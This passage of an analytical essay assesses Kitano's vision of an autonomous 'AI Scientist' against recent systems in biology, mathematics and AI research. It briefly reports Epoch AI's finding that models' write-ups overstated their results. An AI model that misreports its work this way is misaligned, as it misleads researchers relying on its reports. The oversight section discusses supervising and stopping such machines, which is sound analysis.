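Kitano expects an AI Scientist to run as many instances, built from almost identical components but exploring different areas. One might specialise in yeast enzymes and another in kinases. They would query each other, and two could combine their knowledge in a new instance. He argues that major discoveries often connect distant fields, and gives the gene-editing tool CRISPR–Cas9 as an example. Adam's mistake is a small case where this might have helped, because an instance specialising in enzymes could have queried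 one specialising in kinases about YIL033C. Kitano notes that an instance's discoveries would depend on where it started, which is hard to reconcile with an unbiased search.

Some components could be people, either experts who contribute knowledge or supervisors who direct and monitor the system. Human scientists would mostly work with individual instances.

Some instances could also act as Problem Solvers and others as Explorers. A Problem Solver might study a yeast enzyme that is a possible target for antifungal drugs, while an Explorer might work through every enzyme, important or not. Kitano expects the most money to go to work with high returns, and he thinks AI Scientists will develop only if human scientists find them useful. Both conditions favour the Problem Solver. He suggests that some institutions may let their machines explore freely, but doesn't explain why they would keep paying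 for it.

Kitano imagines autonomy arriving in stages. AI begins as a tool for isolated tasks, such as classifying images. It then automates complex work that people have specified in advance, and he places Adam and Eve at this stage. (King disagrees about Adam and calls its discoveries autonomous.) Next, the machine becomes semi-autonomous: people choose the question and it decides how to answer. People could ask it to find a way to turn one specific cell type into another, but "cure cancer" would be too abstract at first.

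Finally, the machine would choose its own questions. It might work down from very broad goals or build on its earlier discoveries, but Kitano admits that the mechanism for this "is yet to be seen". Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, instead expect AI to do the large-scale exploration and experiments while people remain central to framing the problems, judging the results and taking responsibility for them.

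### Who would control it?

Kitano recognises that an AI Scientist could make discoveries that harm people or the planet. He writes that what it discovers "fully depends on how the owner uses such capability". He wants human supervisors to guard against misuse, and thinks strict ethical guidelines and enforcement may be necessary as the machine becomes more autonomous. He also expects consequences for national security "of the highest level". In *When robots become researchers*, an interview for OIST, the Okinawa institute where he leads a research unit, he predicts international regulations to prevent misuse. Intellectual property would stay with the human researchers, since they decide to run the machine, monitor it and are responsible for the outcome.

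Kitano describes almost no mechanism for any of this. He doesn't specify who would approve an experiment, which experiments the machine should refuse, what the supervisors would see, or how they would stop it. He predicts that most institutions will monitor their AI Scientists, but the reason he gives is the running cost. His rule about responsibility is also hard to reconcile with his scenario of a developer who hides an AI behind an invented researcher.

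The horizon problem makes oversight harder, because nobody can reliably tell which minor results will lead to a dangerous discovery. Supervisors would also struggle to keep up with the number of experiments, since Adam could already start about 1,000 a day and Kitano wants far more.

King builds safety into his own design with a "safety and permissions governor", a record of every important decision and action, and interfaces that let people inspect the machine's reasoning and intervene. Safety rules would also restrict the protocols that robots carry out. This improves on a general call for monitoring, although somebody still has to decide what the governor should block.

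### What have people built since?

King sorts current systems into four overlapping classes: programs that make predictions, agents based on language models, self-driving laboratories, and integrated AI Scientists. The agents and the laboratories each have about half of what Kitano wants.

Co-Scientist uses several agents to propose, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, then refine the best. Robin combines agents that search the literature with agents that analyse data, so it can propose an experiment, interpret the result and revise its hypothesis. Both systems resemble Kitano's hypothesis generator and argumentation module, though Co-Scientist's ranking makes it closer to a Problem Solver than an Explorer. King judges that both lack a fully automated physical loop, because people still have to carry out or help with the experiments.

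Self-driving laboratories have the opposite strengths. A-Lab makes inorganic materials, and SAMPLE designs, builds and tests proteins. In both, robots do the physical work and software uses the results to choose the next experiment. But people define the range of candidates to search, and such a laboratory can improve a material or protein without proposing an explanation of why it works.

Several groups are now trying to combine AI reasoning with automated experiments. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that researchers have extended Co-Scientist towards physical experiments, with protocols and code that machines can execute. Adam's most direct descendant is an updated version of Eve, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, that now has language models and automated reasoning. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological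 discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a closed-loop laboratory that identifies questions about yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results with minimal human intervention. A more ambitious system, Genesis, is meant to control 1,000 miniature bioreactors and run 1,000 cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day, according to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026).

These systems come close to Kitano's basic loop, but only within narrow limits. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that language models with laboratory tools can close parts of the loop in a restricted setting, which is well short of a general scientist that works unattended. Zitnik's *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) notes that laboratories have confirmed several AI findings but calls the evidence for the full loop "still often anecdotal". The equipment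 also needs human attention, as the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) makes clear.

Connecting a language model to a robot also does not solve a problem Adam had. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can follow a correct protocol, obtain a real measurement and still attach an unsupported explanation to it, and that nothing in the physical loop will catch the error. Adam measured the growth of its yeast correctly, but the measurements could not show that it had overlooked the kinase.

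## Can discovery be scaled as Kitano claims?

Kitano wants "a continuous flow of discoveries at scale", and he believes the main limit on that flow is how fast a machine can generate and test hypotheses.

This claim conflates hypotheses, verified results and important discoveries, which may grow at very different rates. Suppose a machine runs *N* tests a year, a share *v* of them gives a true and new result, and a share *s* of those results turns out to be important. It then makes *N* × *v* × *s* important discoveries a year. Faster experiments raise *N*, but the number of important discoveries grows in proportion only if *v* and *s* don't fall. They could easily fall, because a laboratory that can run only a few tests usually starts with its best ideas and uses extra capacity to test less promising ones.

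Hypotheses are the easiest of the three to scale. Kitano cites neural networks that predicted links between molecules and diseases using only articles published at least a year before researchers found those links. But generating more ideas doesn't always lead to more distant ones. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a system that built a graph of linked concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. It kept adding concepts, but after a few hundred rounds the new ones no longer took it further from its starting point.

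### The arithmetic of testing everything

Suppose a machine removes yeast genes in combination and measures how well the yeast grows. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, which make about 18 million pairs (6,000 × 5,999 / 2) and 36 billion triples. The machine tests each combination once and initially runs 1,000 tests a day, roughly the number of experiments Adam could start daily.

| Tests a day | All pairs | All triples | One triple in 1,000 |
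|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49 years | 98,500 years | 98.5 years |
| 10,000 (robots ten times faster) | 4.9 years | 9,850 years | 9.9 years |
| 1,000,000 (100 laboratories with those robots) | 18 days | 98.5 years | 36 days |

In practice, biologists can sometimes avoid running a separate test for each combination by growing many strains together in one flask. That would change every row of the table, but not the ratios between columns. Going from pairs to triples multiplies the work by about 2,000, and going from triples to sets of four multiplies it by about 1,500. So the thousandfold speedup in the table isn't quite enough to offset adding one more gene to the combinations.

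Extra laboratories don't save time when each experiment depends on the last. Twenty experiments of five days each, run in sequence, take 100 days in one laboratory or in a thousand. Only quicker experiments reduce the total. Faster robots can help with this, but yeast cells still take time to grow.

Selection could help much more, if it favors important triples. A rule that keeps one triple in 1,000 at random also discards 99.9 percent of the important ones, so each test is no more productive than before. A rule that kept the same share of all triples but half of the important ones would make each test 500 times as productive.

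Testing more hypotheses also produces more errors. Suppose one pair in 10,000 has a real effect, and the test never misses a real effect but gives a false positive 1 percent of the time. Testing all 18 million pairs would give about 1,800 real effects and 180,000 false positives. If the errors are random, retesting the positives removes most of them, leaving about 1,800 false positives after the second round and 18 after the third. The two extra rounds add only about 1 percent to the number of tests. But repetition doesn't remove errors that come from the machine's own assumptions. For example, repeating Adam's growth experiments on YIL033C would not have revealed the kinase.

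After all this the machine would have about 1,800 verified results and no measure of which ones matter.

### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

Mathematics is the field most favorable to Kitano's claim, because a computer can both search for results and check them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to DeBardeleben, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems. That is about one family of results for every 11 problems. DeBardeleben also reports that an average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs also have a version written for Lean, a program that checks every step.

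Some of the results are clearly important. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, describes two of OpenAI's proofs in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). One, which also has a version for Lean, settles the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many optimisation problems even a slight improvement on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which means that a fast way to achieve it would also give fast solutions to a huge class of other problems. The other shows that randomness adds no power to a computation with very little memory. So in mathematics all three quantities have grown, including the one that is hardest to scale. (There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so none of this completes the challenge.)

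The search that produced these proofs was wide across problems, since the model tried thousands and failed at most of them. But people had already stated those problems and thought them worth solving, which is a strong filter. An unbiased search in Kitano's sense would also have included propositions that nobody had ever cared about.

Within a single problem, the model must have been very selective about which steps it tried. If a proof needed only 100 steps with ten options at each, there would be 10^100 possible sequences. A program that tried a billion per second would get through about 10^13 in three hours. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction, which also sounds more like directed reasoning than enumeration. OpenAI did use a large number of agents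 on at least one problem. As many as 10,000 worked on its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. But those agents were reasoning in parallel, and nothing suggests that they went through the possibilities one by one.

Older systems came closer to generating and testing. Google DeepMind's FunSearch had a language model write programs, scored them automatically and built on the results. It found the largest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound in the cap set problem, which concerns large sets of points with no three in a line. AlphaEvolve used a similar loop to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

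Records for the degree–diameter problem suggest how fast such a field can move. The problem is to find the largest network in which no point has more than a given number of links and no two points are more than a given number of steps apart. A public table lists the best known network for 126 combinations of those two limits. DeBardeleben counted 192 new records in roughly the first nine months of 2026, across 80 of the 126 entries. He cautions that the historical log is incomplete and that the count doesn't prove AI caused the rise. These records are still roughly what Kitano's flow of discoveries would look like, although many of the entries are probably of interest only to specialists.

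### AI research, where checking costs more

The evidence for the same flow in AI research is less encouraging, even though experiments there also run on computers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but their scores are hard to interpret because they already knew of the human method.

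Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) ran a more open-ended test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Slow laboratory work can't explain these failures, because the agents could generate and test ideas without a laboratory. They seem to have lacked good ideas, good choices of experiment or an honest reading of the results. That counts against Kitano's view that the speed of the cycle is the main limit.

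The two studies don't count very heavily, because they cover one training method and two questions, and thousands of dollars is a small budget for AI research. Newer models may also do better. But more activity doesn't settle the matter either. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, and that the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached a record. He adds that the measurements are preliminary, that more computing power may explain part of the rise in experiments, and that throughput need not mean scientific progress.

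### Biology, where somebody has to run the experiment

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced the first finding from a biology laboratory it had set up that spring. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its Claude agents made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The agents were looking at reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and found a family of them in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for each enzyme sits beside a partner gene of unknown function and a long row of DNA repeats. The researchers named these enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. The repeats are reminiscent of CRISPR, which biologists also first noticed as an odd repeating sequence in bacterial DNA.

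In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues chose the problem themselves, picking reverse transcriptases as a test case, and had Claude survey a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. Zhang Mengran (2026) describes the rest of the search in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*. From a single prompt, about 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours. They narrowed nearly 200,000 reverse transcriptases to about 3,500 candidate systems, then to 20. One agent noticed tandem repeats in the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and submitted the case for human review.

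The agents used about 210 million tokens (fragments of words or DNA text), or roughly 1,000 for each enzyme, so they can't have looked closely at most of the enzymes. They searched broadly at first and then concentrated on whatever looked odd, much as Cang recommends, so the search was not exhaustive.

It may have scaled up the noticing of anomalies. Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary genome-mining software sorts sequences by features people specified in advance, so it misses anomalies that don't involve those features. Human experts can catch them, but can't read millions of sequences. The session transcripts show that Claude recognised the repeats directly from the DNA. This is an advance on the automated discovery that Kitano knew in 2021, and is relevant to his wish for searches free of human expectations.

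People still ran the experiments. Anthropic's scientists confirmed that the repeats are active during infection and yield a set of distinct short RNAs. Nobody yet knows what those RNAs or the partner gene do. The agents therefore produced a good hypothesis, which the scientists partly verified.

Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT, called the result an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery, according to Zhang Mengran. Other biologists were angry. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) quotes a biologist's widely shared post, which the chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed. The post argues that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The biologist has a point, since more than two decades passed between the first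 sighting of CRISPR repeats and CRISPR gene editing.

The finding may not have been new, either. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had already found the pattern, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre's team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that he wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies this. If Mestre's team was first and Anthropic is right, the agents rediscovered the pattern independently, which is still good evidence of what they can do, but if information did leak, the case is very weak evidence.

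MIT Technology Review also objects more broadly that presenting an AI system as the discoverer is misleading, because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools. In December, two winners of the 2026 Nobel Prize in medicine likewise said that AI could lead to discoveries if researchers use it as a tool and don't rely on it entirely, according to Digital Journal's *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026).

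The objection is stronger as a point about scale than as a point about credit, where it would apply almost as well to any human laureate. The agents needed DNA databases that many laboratories had filled over decades, and people still have to work out the finding's function, repeat the work and find a use for it. Running 9,500 agents instead of 950 would produce many more candidates without speeding up any of that. Anthropic says it aims for a way of working in which agents collaborate with people at every step.

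Protein design gives a cleaner measure of what better selection can do. Anthropic had its models design binders, small proteins that latch onto a target, as many drugs do. Between 22 and 35 percent of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. At those rates, a laboratory would need to test about 29 to 45 designs to get ten working binders, instead of 67 to 100. That reduction is useful but far smaller than the 500-fold gain in the yeast illustration. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, which still takes weeks. Anthropic concedes in *Claude accelerates protein design* that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast.

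### Does the bottleneck move to selection?

Even if generating hypotheses takes almost no effort, somebody still has to decide which ones to test. DeBardeleben argues that this choice then becomes one of the main limits on science, along with access to the physical world, validation, and institutions that can be held accountable for decisions. In his account, a system selects twice. It first decides where to use its own computing, where mistakes have fairly minor consequences. It then sends a small share of its proposals to a laboratory or telescope, where time spent on a bad idea can't be recovered.

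The obvious reply is that a machine good enough to generate the hypotheses should also be good at choosing among them. DeBardeleben answers that reasoning can't supply a measurement nobody has made. That seems right, but it concerns physical access more than selection. He and Kitano largely agree about physical access, since Kitano also expects experiments to determine how fast discovery proceeds. DeBardeleben's case about selection itself is more empirical. He cites work in which automated ranking of hypotheses remained far from reliable, even on a benchmark of hypotheses that people had already published.

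Kitano would probably reply that this emphasis on selection brings back the horizon problem. A better filter would find promising hypotheses faster, but it would also discard more of the dull steps that lead somewhere unexpected. He would rather make tests so cheap that choosing which hypotheses to test matters less.

This reply works well when the search space is small. At a million tests a day, the machine in the yeast illustration could try every pair of genes in under three weeks, so ranking them first would hardly be worthwhile. The reply fails for triples, which would take the same machine almost a century to test. DeBardeleben's own remedy is to reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of the programme. If the machine spent a tenth of its tests on triples chosen at random, it would cover about 0.1 percent of them a year. That might reveal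 whether the filter was missing something common, but the machine would almost certainly miss a rare and important triple.

### Is progress "ahead of schedule"?

King wrote in August 2026 that "progress is ahead of schedule", though it is unclear which schedule he means, because the challenge has only one date, 2050. He is well placed to judge, having led the work on Adam and Eve, but he is also an advocate of the challenge and presents Adam as the ancestor of the whole field. In the same article he writes that no existing system matches the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist, and that people remain better at identifying questions that are important "rather than merely tractable". The mathematical results arrived two months later and would have strengthened his case.

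His scale of autonomy is more useful than the verdict. It has six levels, which measure how much people intervene:

| Level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculations and searches on request | All the scientific work |
| 1 | One bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task and interpret the result |
| 2 | Several linked tasks, perhaps proposing hypotheses or experiments | Select, pass on information and approve, repeatedly |
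| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments, analyses them and updates its model | Set the question and the permitted experiments |
| 4 | Runs a research programme, including its own subsidiary questions | Set broad goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Stay out of the discovery process |

The ART project as a whole fits Level 2 best. The agents worked for 21 hours from one prompt and decided for themselves what counted as odd, which looks a little like Level 4. But people reviewed their candidates and did all the laboratory work. Adam, built almost two decades earlier, fits Level 3 because it chose and ran its own experiments within a question that people had set.

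King's scale doesn't imply that Adam was the better scientist, which would be a silly conclusion. He wants people to report autonomy separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, risk and the significance of the discoveries. A Level 3 machine could make a more important discovery than a Level 5 machine.

King requires a documented contribution for success, and the ART transcripts partly provide one by recording how Claude noticed the repeats. The experiments support the claim that the repeats are active. The finding's significance depends on what the system does inside the phage, which will take more laboratory work to determine.
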